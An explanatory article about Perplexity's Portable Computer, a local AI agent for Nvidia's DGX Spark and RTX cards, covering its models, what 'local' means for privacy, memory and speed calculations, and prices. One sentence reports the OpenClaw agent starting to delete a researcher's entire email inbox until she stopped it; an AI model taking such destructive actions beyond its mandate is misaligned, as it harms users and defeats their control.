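# Perplexity's Portable Computer on Nvidia's DGX Spark: local models, offline tools and cloud limits

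## What Portable Computer is

Portable Computer is an AI agent from Perplexity that runs on the user's own Nvidia hardware. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in several steps, with tools to open files, run commands and use outside services. Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, released Portable Computer on 25 August 2026 in partnership with Nvidia. The lead machine for the launch was Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work. Work that stays on the machine costs nothing beyond the subscription, because Perplexity charges credits, its unit of billing, only for work in the cloud.

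Nuñez (2026) reported in *Perplexity partners with Nvidia to launch Portable Computer* that Pro, Max, Enterprise Pro and Enterprise Max subscribers could install Portable Computer on the first day. Even someone who never uses the cloud needs one of these plans, according to Quijano in *Nvidia and Perplexity partner to bring AI to local hardware*, which lists Pro at $20 a month and Max at $200.

The first release ran only on Linux. Accounts differ on whether it supported NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX PRO graphics cards at launch. NVIDIA described support for them as "coming soon", while Nuñez reported that Linux PCs with such a card and at least 24 GB of VRAM (the card's own memory) qualified from the start. NVIDIA's *Sparks Fly* (2026), from early September, lists the cards as supported on Linux. A Windows version with the same memory requirement was out by 15 September, and Tom's Hardware's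 *Perplexity’s local AI agent comes to Windows* mentions scheduled recurring tasks among its additions.

Much of the launch coverage drew on a joint briefing that Perplexity and Nvidia held the day before, and both companies had something to sell. SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity AI launches Portable Computer on-device AI agent* (2026) noted that Nvidia was also reportedly considering an investment that could value Perplexity at more than $30 billion. Performance figures from that week therefore deserve some caution.

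### From Computer to Portable Computer

Portable Computer descends from Computer, a cloud agent that Perplexity launched on 25 February 2026. A user described a result, such as a website or a report, and Computer divided the job among sub-agents and chose a model for each part (Jones, 2026, *Perplexity launches ‘Computer’ super agent*). It used 19 models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for planning and coding and Google's Gemini for deep research. At first, only Max subscribers had access.

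Everything ran in Perplexity's cloud, which the company presented as a safety feature. OpenClaw, by contrast, is an open-source agent that people install on their own machines with wide access to files and accounts. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, compared that approach to malware in an interview for *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment* (Goldman, 2026). VentureBeat reported that, in the week of the launch, Meta researcher Summer Yue described running to her Mac mini to stop OpenClaw from deleting her entire email inbox.

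With its next product, Personal Computer, Perplexity gave up part of that position. Personal Computer first ran on a dedicated Mac mini connected to the user's local apps and Perplexity's servers, and Perplexity opened a waitlist for it. On 7 May 2026 the company added it to a new Mac app and opened it to Pro and Enterprise subscribers, according to MacRumors' *Perplexity's New Mac App Brings Personal Computer to Pro Users* (2026). Perplexity's Beejoli Shah told MacTech (2026) that it "gives that cloud agent access to the local environment where work happens". The files were on the Mac, but the models mostly were not. Engadget's *Perplexity opens up its Personal Computer AI assistant to all Mac users* reported that most of the heavy work still happened in the cloud, partly to reduce the load on the Mac.

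Portable Computer moves the models and the control software onto the device as well. Nate Kupp, who runs infrastructure and enterprise engineering at Perplexity, said the app has the same interface as Computer. At launch, a local task ran on one model, either Qwen 3.8 27B or a version of it that Perplexity had trained further, whereas Computer could draw on 19.

The move partly reverses what Srinivas argued in February, but his objection concerned what an agent can reach on a machine, which is separate from where its model runs. Perplexity addresses that objection with a sandbox, an operating-system restriction on the files, processes and network connections that the agent's tools may use.

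Press coverage has confused the three names. Gizmodo's *Perplexity Launches Local AI Model That Will Run on Your GPU* attributes Personal Computer's Mac mini setup to Computer, and both Quijano and SiliconANGLE write "Personal Computer" in places where they clearly mean Portable Computer.

### The parts of a local agent

HotHardware's *Perplexity Portable Computer Turns NVIDIA DGX Spark Into…* lists the three parts of a local agent as a model, a server and a harness. The server, also called the inference engine, loads the model and produces its output. The harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions and tools and manages what it reads.

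Suppose a user has a folder of twenty PDF reports and wants a 300-word summary of each. The model is a large file of numbers that does nothing by itself. The inference engine loads it into memory, feeds it text and collects its output. The harness supplies the input text, which includes the user's request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model typically starts by outputting a short command to list the folder's contents. The harness runs the command and adds the file names to the text. The model then outputs a command to read the first PDF, so the harness extracts the words from the file and adds them too. The model can now produce a summary, which the harness saves to disk before the process repeats with the second report.

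The model accesses files on disk only through tools that the harness runs, so a sandbox around those tools can limit the whole agent.

Many people built such a setup before August 2026, but they had to choose a model, find an inference engine that could run it, work out the right settings and keep all of it up to date. Portable Computer installs the three parts together, along with the sandbox and the connectors, which link the agent to services such as Gmail, Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. Users will also be able to bring their own model and inference engine, according to Tom's Guide's *Perplexity’s new local-first AI runs on your PC*.

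### Tokens, parameters and speed

A few quantities determine whether a job like the twenty reports fits on a machine and how long it takes.

A **token** is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often part of a word. In English, 1,000 tokens is roughly 750 words. If each report has ten pages of 500 words, one report is about 6,700 tokens and the folder about 133,000.

The **context window** is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including instructions, file contents and its own output. Nuñez gives the advertised window of Qwen 3.8 27B as 260,000 tokens and SiliconANGLE gives 256,000, but these are probably the same number rounded differently. The whole folder would fit in the advertised window, but Perplexity found that the model begins to struggle beyond about 100,000 tokens, so a harness works better if it processes the reports one at a time and keeps only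 the summaries.

**Parameters** are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and "27B" means 27 billion parameters. A **dense model**, such as Qwen 3.8 27B, uses all its parameters for every token. A **mixture-of-experts model** uses only some of them. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which Perplexity announced as a later option, has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token. HotHardware gives speeds on a DGX Spark of 12 tokens per second for the dense model and 60 for the mixture-of-experts model. It adds that mixture-of-experts models tend to be somewhat less capable than dense models of similar size.

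**Quantization** means storing a model's parameters with fewer bits, which loses a little precision. At 16 bits each, 27 billion parameters take up 54 GB, more than twice what a 24 GB graphics card can hold. At 4 bits they take up 13.5 GB, though real 4-bit files are somewhat larger because some parts of the model keep more bits. The rest of the card's memory has to hold the context. The smaller file also makes output faster. NVIDIA measured a roughly 4-bit version of Qwen 3.8 27B at 131 tokens per second on a GeForce RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card, using a technique that predicts several tokens at a time.

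Inference has two phases, **prefill and decoding**. During prefill, the engine reads the input, processing many tokens in parallel. It then writes the output during decoding, normally one token at a time. Summarizing a single report in 300 words involves about 6,700 tokens of prefill and 400 of decoding. Twenty summaries make 8,000 tokens of output, which takes eleven minutes at 12 tokens per second and a little over two minutes at 60. Prefill adds to that time, as does any reasoning the model writes before it answers.

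### Three meanings of "local"

People who call an agent local may mean that the model runs on the device, that no data leaves the device, or that the task needs no network connection. Much of the confusion about Portable Computer comes from treating these three claims as one.

Perplexity's firmest claim is that every task starts on the device, and that a step goes to a stronger model in the cloud only if the user approves. This is the main difference from Personal Computer, which also sat on the user's desk and worked with the user's files but did most of its computing elsewhere.

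Whether data leaves the device depends on the task, as two demonstrations at the launch briefing showed. In one, the agent went through a folder of investment documents and 1099s, the American tax forms that report income such as dividends, and flagged fees that the fictional investor could have avoided. None of that data had to leave the machine. In the other, the agent analysed a file of user data from a startup and posted its findings to a Slack channel, which puts them on Slack's servers even if the model runs locally. A web search poses a similar problem on a smaller scale, because the query leaves the device and, if the model wrote it after reading a private document, can reveal some of the document's contents.

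As a safeguard, the agent asks the user before it uses web search or a cloud model, according to *Perplexity launches a local AI agent with zero token costs* (Gangwar, 2026). SiliconANGLE reports that it also asks before sending data to external tools and blocks unauthorised network connections. This gives the user some control over what leaves the machine, but data still leaves once the user agrees, and approving requests without reading them offers little protection. The credit counter stayed at zero throughout the tax demonstration, but it measures charges for cloud work rather than outgoing data, so checking it can't replace reading the requests.

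The claim about the network is the hardest to meet. Once the model is on the disk, the inference engine can produce tokens without a connection, and tools that only handle local files can also run offline. Web search, connectors to online services and cloud models need a connection. Installation does too, because the app downloads its components, and a subscription requires a Perplexity account. Quijano says that local use requires a subscription but does not say how often, if ever, the app has to verify it online.

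The table shows how the three claims apply to the kinds of tasks described so far, assuming the software is already installed and leaving aside any subscription check.

| Task | Does the model run on the device? | Does all the data stay there? | Does it work without a network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a folder of PDFs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Analyse a data file and post the findings to Slack | Yes | No, the findings go to Slack | Only the analysis |
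| Answer a question with the help of web search | Yes | No, the query goes out | No |
| Send one hard step to a cloud model | Not for that step | No, the content of the step goes out | No |
| Summarise a Mac's files with Personal Computer | Mostly no | No | No |

Running a model locally guarantees neither privacy nor offline use. A user can test any particular task by unplugging the network cable and turning off Wi-Fi. If the task still finishes, its model must have run on the device, and it cannot have sent anything out while disconnected. The program could still store information and upload it when the connection returns.

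## Choosing the local model

Portable Computer launched with two local models, Qwen 3.8 27B and PPLX 27B. Qwen 3.8 27B comes from the Qwen team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and anyone can download its weights. PPLX 27B is the same model after further training by Perplexity, so the two share a design. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which Perplexity announced for later, works quite differently. The figures in the table come from the model cards, the technical descriptions that Qwen and NVIDIA (2026) publish with their weights.

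| | Qwen 3.8 27B and PPLX 27B | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Dense | Mixture-of-experts |
| Parameters | 27 billion | 30 billion |
| Parameters used for each token | 27 billion | 3 billion |
| Advertised context window | 262,144 tokens | Up to 1 million tokens |
| Input | Text, images and video | Text |
| Status in Portable Computer | Available since launch | Announced as "coming soon" |

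### Qwen 3.8 27B

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In a conventional model, every layer uses full attention, which compares each new token with all the earlier ones. This requires the inference engine to store a set of numbers for every token it has read, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Qwen 3.8 27B uses full attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. The other 48 use Gated DeltaNet, which condenses everything read so far into a fixed-size store and updates it with each token. Three Gated DeltaNet layers come before each full-attention layer.

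The memory saving can be calculated from the model card. Each full-attention layer stores 2,048 numbers per token (four heads, each with a key and a value of 256 numbers). Sixteen such layers store 32,768 numbers per token, or about 66 KB at 16 bits per number, so a text of 100,000 tokens takes up 6.6 GB. If all 64 layers used full attention, it would take up 26 GB, more than a 24 GB graphics card can hold even without the model. However, a fixed-size store can't keep every detail of a long text, so the model still needs some full-attention layers to look up exact passages.

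Qwen says users can extend the advertised context window to a million tokens with YaRN, which rescales how the model represents each token's position. Common inference engines then apply the same rescaling to short texts, which can worsen results, so Qwen advises using YaRN only for jobs that need the longer window. Few Portable Computer users will have reason to extend it, since Perplexity saw the model struggle well below the standard limit.

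Qwen also trained the model for multi-token prediction. A small extra part of the model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them in a single pass. The engine keeps the proposals before the first one that fails. This speeds up decoding, especially for predictable text such as routine code.

Alibaba's original model already has multi-token prediction, which speeds up text generation. SiliconANGLE instead credits Perplexity with adding it and describes it as a way to process prompts faster. Perplexity may have added a related technique. Quijano, who attended the launch briefing for Jon Peddie Research, reports that the demonstration used a build labelled "Qwen 3.8 27B DFlash2 (GB10)". GB10 is the chip in the DGX Spark, and DFlash is a method in which a separate, smaller model proposes the tokens.

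By default, Qwen 3.8 27B writes out its reasoning before it answers, at the highest of three effort levels. According to the Qwen team, lowering the effort makes each reply quicker but doesn't always help an agent finish a job sooner, because a badly reasoned step can fail and force a retry.

The model accepts images as input, so it could in principle read a chart or a scanned page directly. It is less clear whether Portable Computer uses this ability. HotHardware mentions PDF and text files among the things the app can read, but not images. Anyone with many scanned documents may want to test a few pages first.

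The model's licence is Apache 2.0, according to a copy of Qwen's model card published by FriendliAI, a company that hosts AI models. Apache 2.0 allows commercial use, modification and redistribution, provided the licence and copyright notices stay with the weights. A company can therefore use the model for client work, or train its own version as Perplexity did, without negotiating with Alibaba.

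### PPLX 27B and post-training on a harness

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. During post-training, developers adjust the same parameters by training on narrower tasks, such as following instructions and using tools. Alibaba had already put Qwen 3.8 27B through both stages, and Perplexity then post-trained it further on its own harness.

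An extra round of training can help because each harness has its own conventions. One may require a shell command to search for a file, while another requires a structured request with named fields. A model that hasn't been trained on a harness relies on the instructions in its context window, and a small model is more likely to get them wrong. It may call a tool that doesn't exist or finish before saving the file. Training on the harness builds its conventions into the model's parameters, so the model makes fewer such mistakes and the instructions can be shorter.

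Given the folder of twenty PDF reports, a model might open all twenty before it writes the first summary, filling its context window with text it doesn't need yet. Training that favours successful runs in the harness could teach it to finish one report before it opens the next. This would improve how the model manages the job while leaving its knowledge much the same.

The same model can perform very differently in different harnesses. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency*, which describes an experiment with an earlier Qwen model, reports that GPT-5 scored 49.6% with the Codex CLI harness and 33.9% with Mini-SWE-Agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. OpenAI makes both GPT-5 and Codex CLI, so the result fits Perplexity's argument, reported by Nuñez, that developers should design a local model and its harness together, though it doesn't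 show how much Perplexity gained by doing so.

In Perplexity's own test of 53 office tasks, PPLX 27B scored slightly higher than the original Qwen model, 85.4% to 82.6%, according to TechSpot. But PPLX 27B used 30% more tokens, which probably makes jobs slower.

Little is known about how Perplexity trained PPLX 27B. Quijano and HotHardware report that the aim was better accuracy, but neither describes the training data or method. Two common methods are supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce examples of successful work, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to good results. Both tend to improve a model most on work that resembles its training tasks. Without knowing those tasks, a user can't predict whether PPLX 27B will handle an unusual job better than the original model.

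Reports also differ on what sets PPLX 27B apart. SiliconANGLE describes it as a version optimised for the DGX Spark, while Geekzone's *Perplexity portable computer is now available on Windows* (2026) describes a Qwen model that Perplexity post-trained for its agent and optimised for RTX graphics cards. The post-training should help on either kind of machine, so owners of RTX machines probably don't need to choose the original model instead.

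### Nemotron 3.5 Lightning

Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on 11 August 2026 for agents that make many quick calls to a model. Its mixture-of-experts layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may need different experts, so all 30 billion parameters have to stay loaded. Most of the other layers are Mamba-2 layers, which keep a fixed-size record of earlier tokens, and a few use attention.

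According to vLLM's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B BF16*, Nvidia trained the model partly on the output of the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra and prepared it for popular agent harnesses. Even the standard version should therefore handle tool calls. The model's licence, OpenMDW 1.1, allows commercial use.

Generating tokens faster does not speed up a whole task by the same proportion. NVIDIA reports that Nemotron generates tokens up to four times as fast as comparable open models but completes tasks only 30% faster. An agent also spends time reading input and waiting for tools, and a weaker model may need more attempts.

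Nemotron is clearly weaker on difficult technical work. Nvidia reports that it scores about 25% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a later version of the terminal test, while Alibaba reports 73% for Qwen 3.8 27B. Each company ran its own tests, but differences in setup alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Nemotron also can't take images as input, and its model card lists only six human languages: English, Spanish, French, German, Italian and Japanese.

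### Which models are in the app

On launch day, NVIDIA said that Perplexity was working on a fine-tuned version of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning for "ultra-fast responses". The announcement of the Windows release three weeks later did not mention it. Geekzone names only the post-trained Qwen 3.8 27B there, although the wording, "a local model, such as", allows for others. Perplexity may have added Nemotron since then, so the app's list of models is worth checking.

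The Nemotron name can cause confusion because a different Nemotron model was part of Portable Computer from the start. The app uses Nemotron 3.5 ASR for dictation, according to HotHardware, but that model can't run the agent.

Sources also disagree about which Qwen models Portable Computer supported at launch. Quijano writes that it supported Qwen 3.6 35B and Qwen 3.8 27B, and that Perplexity had post-trained both. Nuñez, Tom's Guide and TechSpot list Qwen 3.8 27B and PPLX 27B as the two launch models, and HotHardware mentions only the 27B size. Qwen 3.6 35B is an older mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters, so it would have made sense as a faster option.

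The evidence suggests that the app launched with 27B models only. Only Quijano's account differs, and the demonstration it describes used the 27B model. Perplexity may have mentioned the 35B model at the briefing as something it had tested or planned, but it would be unwise to buy a machine assuming the app includes it. Quijano also advises owners of 24 GB cards to start with the 27B model, because the 35B model would need heavy quantization and leave little room for context.

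HotHardware saw a demonstration that included models "from the likes of ChatGPT to Claude" and expected support for a wider range. The models in the demonstration were most likely the cloud models that Portable Computer can use for difficult steps. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their frontier models, so a user can't run them on a DGX Spark.

### Bringing your own model

Perplexity plans to let users bring their own model and inference server, but Tom's Guide gives no date or instructions. The option could suit someone who wants to use the standard Nemotron before Perplexity's version arrives, or a company that already runs a model server. The user would have to do much of the work that Portable Computer normally does. Perplexity's settings may differ, but local servers generally need the same preparation.

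The first step is finding a version of the model that suits both the machine and the inference server. The 16-bit files for Qwen 3.8 27B fit on a DGX Spark, but a 24 GB card needs a quantized version. llama.cpp, an open-source inference engine, needs that version in the GGUF format, while vLLM, an engine designed to handle many requests at once, can use Nvidia's 4-bit NVFP4 format. Some quantized versions omit features. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 27B AWQ*, for instance, lacks multi-token prediction, which speeds up generation.

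The user then starts the server. With vLLM, the command `vllm serve Qwen/Qwen3.8-27B` downloads the original model if necessary, loads it and serves it to other programs through an OpenAI-compatible API. OpenAI introduced this request format for its own models, and many local servers have adopted it. A harness that supports it needs the server's address, the model's name and sometimes a key. Portable Computer will probably use this format too, though Tom's Guide doesn't specify one.

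Several settings can cause trouble even when the server starts normally:

- **Context length and parallel requests.** In a test on two 24 GB cards, FriendliAI found room for 697,368 tokens when the server handled one request at a time, but only 32,516 when it allowed eight. Each parallel request needs its own Gated DeltaNet store, which takes memory away from the context. For a single agent that reads long documents, one request at a time is the safer setting.
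- **Tool calls.** Each family of models writes tool calls in its own format, and the server needs the matching parser to convert them. With the wrong parser, a command to open a file may reach the harness as ordinary text, and nothing happens.
- **Sampling.** These settings control how much chance goes into the choice of each token. For work with reasoning switched on, Qwen recommends a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. If the model repeats itself endlessly, a higher presence penalty can help, but it may also make the model mix languages.
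- **Software versions.** New models often need a recent engine. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning requires vLLM 0.27.1 or later, for example.

The server's address affects privacy as well. Qwen's example for SGLang, another inference engine, lets the server accept connections from other devices on the network. Someone who uses a single machine should restrict the server to connections from that machine. Alibaba's hosted service, Qwen Cloud, accepts the same kind of request as a local server, so a user who brings their own model and enters Qwen Cloud's address would send the agent's prompts to a data centre.

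There are many candidates. NVIDIA lists Meta's Muse Glimmer, a dense model with 30 billion parameters, and Poolside AI's Laguna S 2.1, a coding model with 118 billion. A 4-bit version of Laguna fits on a single DGX Spark. But no one has reported that Perplexity has trained either model on its harness, and a larger model may respond more slowly. According to Quijano, Perplexity said at the launch briefing that it chose a mid-sized model partly for its responsiveness.

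### Matching the model to the work

For **document analysis**, PPLX 27B is the best starting point. Perplexity's test included financial analysis and document creation, so the small improvement over the original model is at least relevant here. The extra tokens matter little if the agent can work through a folder overnight. Nemotron's larger advertised context window is a weak reason to wait for it, because a harness can process documents one at a time. Nemotron would also need another tool to extract the text from scans and charts.

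For **coding**, the choice between the two 27B models is less certain. Alibaba's strong coding results are for the original Qwen 3.8 27B, and Alibaba got many of them using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. TechSpot doesn't list coding among the areas in Perplexity's test. A developer could give both models the same three or four bugs with known fixes from an old project and keep the model that solves more of them. Nemotron is a poor choice for anything beyond small, well-defined edits.

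Nemotron should be most useful for **quick, repetitive jobs**. Suppose an agent has to sort 500 invoices and writes 150 tokens for each. At the speeds HotHardware gives for the DGX Spark, generating the output would take about 104 minutes with the dense Qwen model and 21 minutes with Nemotron, not counting the time to read the invoices. Until Nemotron is available in the app, PPLX 27B can do the same job, but more slowly.

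A faster model saves time only if someone doesn't have to check every result. If it misfiles 3% of the invoices, someone has to find 15 mistakes among 500, which could easily take longer than the 83 minutes it saved. A trial run on 50 invoices that a person has already sorted would give a rough idea of the error rate.

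## Choosing the machine: memory, speed and price

The DGX Spark has a lot of memory but reads it slowly. A gaming card such as the GeForce RTX 5090 has a quarter as much memory but reads it more than six times as fast. The amount of memory determines the size of the model and the length of text the machine can hold. The reading speed, called memory bandwidth, limits how quickly the model writes.

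### The DGX Spark and its price

Nvidia's GB10 chip puts an Arm processor and a graphics processor in one package, and both share unified memory. In an ordinary PC, the graphics card has its own memory, and a model runs at full speed only if it fits there. On the Spark, the model can use any memory that the operating system and other programs leave free.

| | DGX Spark |
|---|---|
| Chip | GB10 Grace Blackwell |
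| Processor | 20 Arm cores |
| Unified memory | 128 GB, or 64 GB in a version introduced in October 2026 |
| Memory bandwidth | 273 GB/s |
| Rated AI performance | Up to 1 petaflop (a thousand trillion operations per second) at 4-bit precision |
| Power supply | 240 W |
| Operating system | DGX OS, a version of Ubuntu Linux |
| Price in October 2026 | $4,999 with 64 GB, $6,995 with 128 GB |

NVIDIA's product page lists the chip, the processor and the memory, but not the bandwidth, power draw or price. The usual bandwidth figure, 273 GB/s, is a theoretical maximum. The chip's 256-bit memory connection carries 32 bytes per transfer, at about 8.5 billion transfers a second. The power supply's 240 W rating is also a maximum, and the machine normally draws less.

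The Spark now costs much more than it did when Portable Computer came out. The 128 GB model originally sold for $3,999, and Nvidia's recommended price was $4,699 in August 2026, a figure that many articles about Portable Computer still give. On 2 October, Nvidia responded to the rising cost of memory chips with a 64 GB version. According to Funk (2026) in *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*, Dell's 64 GB model costs $4,999 and the price of the 128 GB Spark has risen to $6,995. Dell's 64 GB model therefore costs $300 more than the recommended price of the 128 GB Spark in August.

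Kampman (2026) calls the 64 GB version "otherwise identical" in *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*. Only Nvidia's partners sell it, including Dell, ASUS, MSI, Gigabyte and Acer.

Portable Computer may not support the cheaper 64 GB machine. At launch, Perplexity's requirements for a Spark included 128 GB of memory and at least 1 TB of storage. The memory requirement may only describe the Sparks then on sale, which all had 128 GB. Perplexity gave much lower memory figures for the models themselves, 32 GB for Qwen 3.8 27B and 36 GB for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, so 64 GB should be enough. Anyone buying a 64 GB machine for Portable Computer should still check Perplexity's current requirements first.

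Adding a second Spark later won't help, because Portable Computer would use only one of them. Quijano reports that Perplexity told the launch briefing it was not working on clusters, although a Spark's network ports can link up to four machines and Nvidia promotes clusters for agents, for example in *Run Local AI Agents with Faster Models and Multi-Node Clustering* (2026). Two 64 GB machines would also cost about $3,000 more than one with 128 GB.

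### How much memory the model needs

The memory has to hold both the model's weights and its context. For Qwen 3.8 27B, the context takes about 66 KB per token, or 17.2 GB for the full advertised window.

Perplexity describes its Qwen model for the Spark as 3-bit, which would come to about 10 GB, but it lists the download as 17.4 GB, or slightly more than 5 bits per parameter. Some layers probably use more than 3 bits per parameter, and the download may include other components, such as a small model that speeds up decoding.

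| Version of the 27B model | Weights only | With 100,000 tokens of context | With 262,144 tokens of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 54 GB | 60.6 GB | 71.2 GB |
| 8-bit | 27 GB | 33.6 GB | 44.2 GB |
| Perplexity's download | 17.4 GB | 24.0 GB | 34.6 GB |
| 4-bit, in theory | 13.5 GB | 20.1 GB | 30.7 GB |

A 24 GB card can hold Perplexity's download, but a context of 100,000 tokens would fill the remaining memory. The inference engine also needs working space, as does the screen if it is connected to the same card. If these take 1.5 GB, about 5 GB remains for context, or 78,000 tokens. That is enough for most single documents, but an agent that keeps several long files, its instructions and its own notes in context can reach the limit.

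A 32 GB card running the same download has room for about 200,000 tokens. Perplexity found that the model begins to struggle beyond about 100,000, so a Spark's extra memory wouldn't make a single agent noticeably better at handling long texts, but it does allow a more precise version of the model. A 128 GB Spark can hold the 16-bit weights and the full context window with 57 GB left over, whereas a 32 GB card with the 8-bit version has room for only about 53,000 tokens.

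Some engines can store the context at 8 bits per number instead of 16, which doubles the number of tokens that fit but loses some precision. Perplexity may already do this on smaller cards. If so, a 24 GB card could hold more than 150,000 tokens.

A Spark can also run several agents or models at once. Each agent needs its own context, so two agents with 100,000 tokens each would use about 13 GB of memory in addition to the weights. Quijano considers the Spark well suited to this work, but for now at least the Windows version of Portable Computer runs only one local model at a time, according to *Perplexity Portable Computer needs 24GB VRAM* (Popular AI, 2026).

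Quijano saw the Spark using 80% of its 128 GB of memory, or about 102 GB, during the launch demonstration. Even the 16-bit version of the model with a full context window would take only 71 GB. The most likely explanation is that the inference engine reserved a large share of the available memory when it started, as some engines do whether or not they will need it.

### How fast the model can write

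A dense model uses all its weights to produce each token, so the chip has to read all of them from memory. The number of tokens per second therefore can't exceed the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights. The Spark's bandwidth is 273 GB/s, so an 8-bit model with 27 GB of weights is limited to about 10 tokens per second. The limit for the same model is about 20 at 4 bits and 5 at 16 bits.

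The engine also has to read the stored context for each new token. With 100,000 tokens in context, the engine reads 20.1 GB for a 4-bit model instead of 13.5 GB, and the limit on a Spark falls from 20 to 14 tokens per second. An agent therefore slows down as a task goes on, even if the steps get no harder.

The table applies the same calculation to the cards that HotHardware names as suitable, using Nvidia's rated bandwidths.

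| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Limit at 4 bits, short context | Limit at 4 bits, 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark | 64 or 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 20 tokens/s | 14 tokens/s |
| GeForce RTX 3090 | 24 GB | 936 GB/s | 69 tokens/s | 47 tokens/s |
| GeForce RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | 75 tokens/s | 50 tokens/s |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 133 tokens/s | 89 tokens/s |

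HotHardware's figure of 12 tokens per second for a dense model on the Spark fits this calculation, which gives a limit of about 16 for Perplexity's 17.4 GB download. Real engines always fall somewhat short of the theoretical bandwidth. But HotHardware doesn't give the model's precision or explain how it got the number, so 12 is better treated as a rough guide than as a test result.

Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 3 billion parameters per token, or 1.5 GB at 4 bits. That would allow about 180 tokens per second, but HotHardware reports 60. Reading the weights takes only five or six milliseconds per token, so other work, such as choosing the experts and starting each calculation, takes up a larger share of the time. Nemotron is still five times as fast as the dense model.

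The limits in the table assume that everything fits in fast memory. HotHardware notes that if the model and its context outgrow a graphics card, some engines move part of the data to the PC's main memory, while vLLM won't run at all. Moving even a little slows the model considerably. An RTX 4090 can read Perplexity's 17.4 GB in about 17 milliseconds, which allows 58 tokens per second. If 2 GB of that must come from main memory at 80 GB/s, a typical rate for a desktop PC, those 2 GB alone take 25 milliseconds, and the limit drops to about 25 tokens per second.

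### How multi-token prediction beats the limit

Nvidia measured 131 tokens per second on an RTX 5090. The test used a format called Q4_K_M, which takes up closer to 5 bits per parameter than 4, so the file is about 16 GB and the card's limit falls from 133 tokens per second to roughly 110. The result exceeds that limit because Nvidia switched on multi-token prediction.

Memory bandwidth limits how many times per second the engine can read the weights. Each pass through them produces one token unless the engine uses multi-token prediction, which lets it check several proposed tokens in a single pass. The extra calculation adds little time because the chip has plenty of unused computing power. Writing 12 tokens per second with a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 0.65 trillion operations per second, and Nvidia rates the Spark at up to 1,000 trillion.

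The gain depends on how often the proposals are right. In Nvidia's test, the model proposed up to three tokens at a time. If each has an independent probability p of being accepted, the average number of tokens per pass is

1 + p + p² + p³.

The 1 is there because every pass produces at least one correct token, even if the first proposal is wrong. A pass produces 2.95 tokens on average when p is 0.8 and 1.9 when p is 0.5. Generating the proposals takes some time, so the real gain is smaller. The gain is largest for code and standard phrases, which are easy to predict, and smaller for unusual prose.

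A mixture-of-experts model benefits less from this method because the tokens in a pass may use different experts. Checking four tokens can therefore mean reading several times as many weights as producing one.

The Spark should benefit too. If bandwidth were the only reason its speed differed from the RTX 5090's, Nvidia's test setup would reach about 20 tokens per second on it. The DFlash2 build shown at the launch briefing suggests that Perplexity uses a related method on the Spark, so Portable Computer may generate text faster than HotHardware's figure of 12 tokens per second.

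Software updates can also increase speed. In September Nvidia reported that changes to llama.cpp had made it up to 1.9 times as fast on an RTX 5090. Multiplying 131 by 1.9 would be a mistake because Nvidia doesn't say which model or earlier version it used for comparison.

### Reading long inputs

An agent often reads far more than it writes. During prefill, when the model processes its input, each pass through the weights covers many tokens, so computing power matters more than memory bandwidth.

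Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 at about 3.4 times the Spark's computing power and 6.6 times its memory bandwidth. The Spark should therefore be slower at reading a prompt, but by a smaller margin than at writing a response.

The coverage of Portable Computer gives no measured prefill rates for the Spark, but the theoretical limit for a 27-billion-parameter model is about 9,000 tokens per second. Such a model needs about 54 billion operations to read a token. Nvidia's figure of 1 petaflop assumes a shortcut that skips half the weights. Ordinary models don't use this shortcut, so their maximum is half that, or 500 trillion operations per second. Real speeds are much lower, partly because engines often convert 4-bit weights to a more precise format before calculating with them.

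How much prefill an agent needs depends on whether the engine can reuse its earlier work. Each time the agent uses a tool, the harness adds the result to the text and sends all of it back to the model. Suppose a task starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and documents, and the text grows by 2,000 tokens after each of 20 calls to the model. An engine that rereads everything on each call processes 580,000 tokens, while one that keeps its stored context and reads only the new text processes 48,000. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per second, the first takes almost ten minutes and the second less than one. Writing 200 tokens per call at 12 tokens per second would add five and a half minutes in both cases.

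Most modern engines can reuse stored context, but only up to the first change in the text. If the harness shortens an old tool result near the beginning, the engine has to reprocess everything after it. Reuse is harder with Qwen 3.8 27B because most of its layers keep a single running summary of the text. The engine can't remove the last few thousand tokens from that summary, so it can go back only to a point where it saved a copy.

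A user can estimate the prefill rate by pasting about 15,000 words of English, or 20,000 tokens, into a new task, asking a short question about the text and using a stopwatch to time the wait for the first word of output. Visible reasoning counts as output. A wait of 20 seconds means about 1,000 tokens per second. If the engine reuses its work, the wait after a second question about the same text should be much shorter.

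### Spark or graphics card

Anyone who already owns an RTX 3090, 4090 or 5090 should try Portable Computer on that card before buying anything. All three meet the memory requirement and should generate text several times as fast as a Spark. Quijano lists the RTX 5090 as the only suitable GeForce card, but covers only Nvidia's latest generation and acknowledges that older cards might work.

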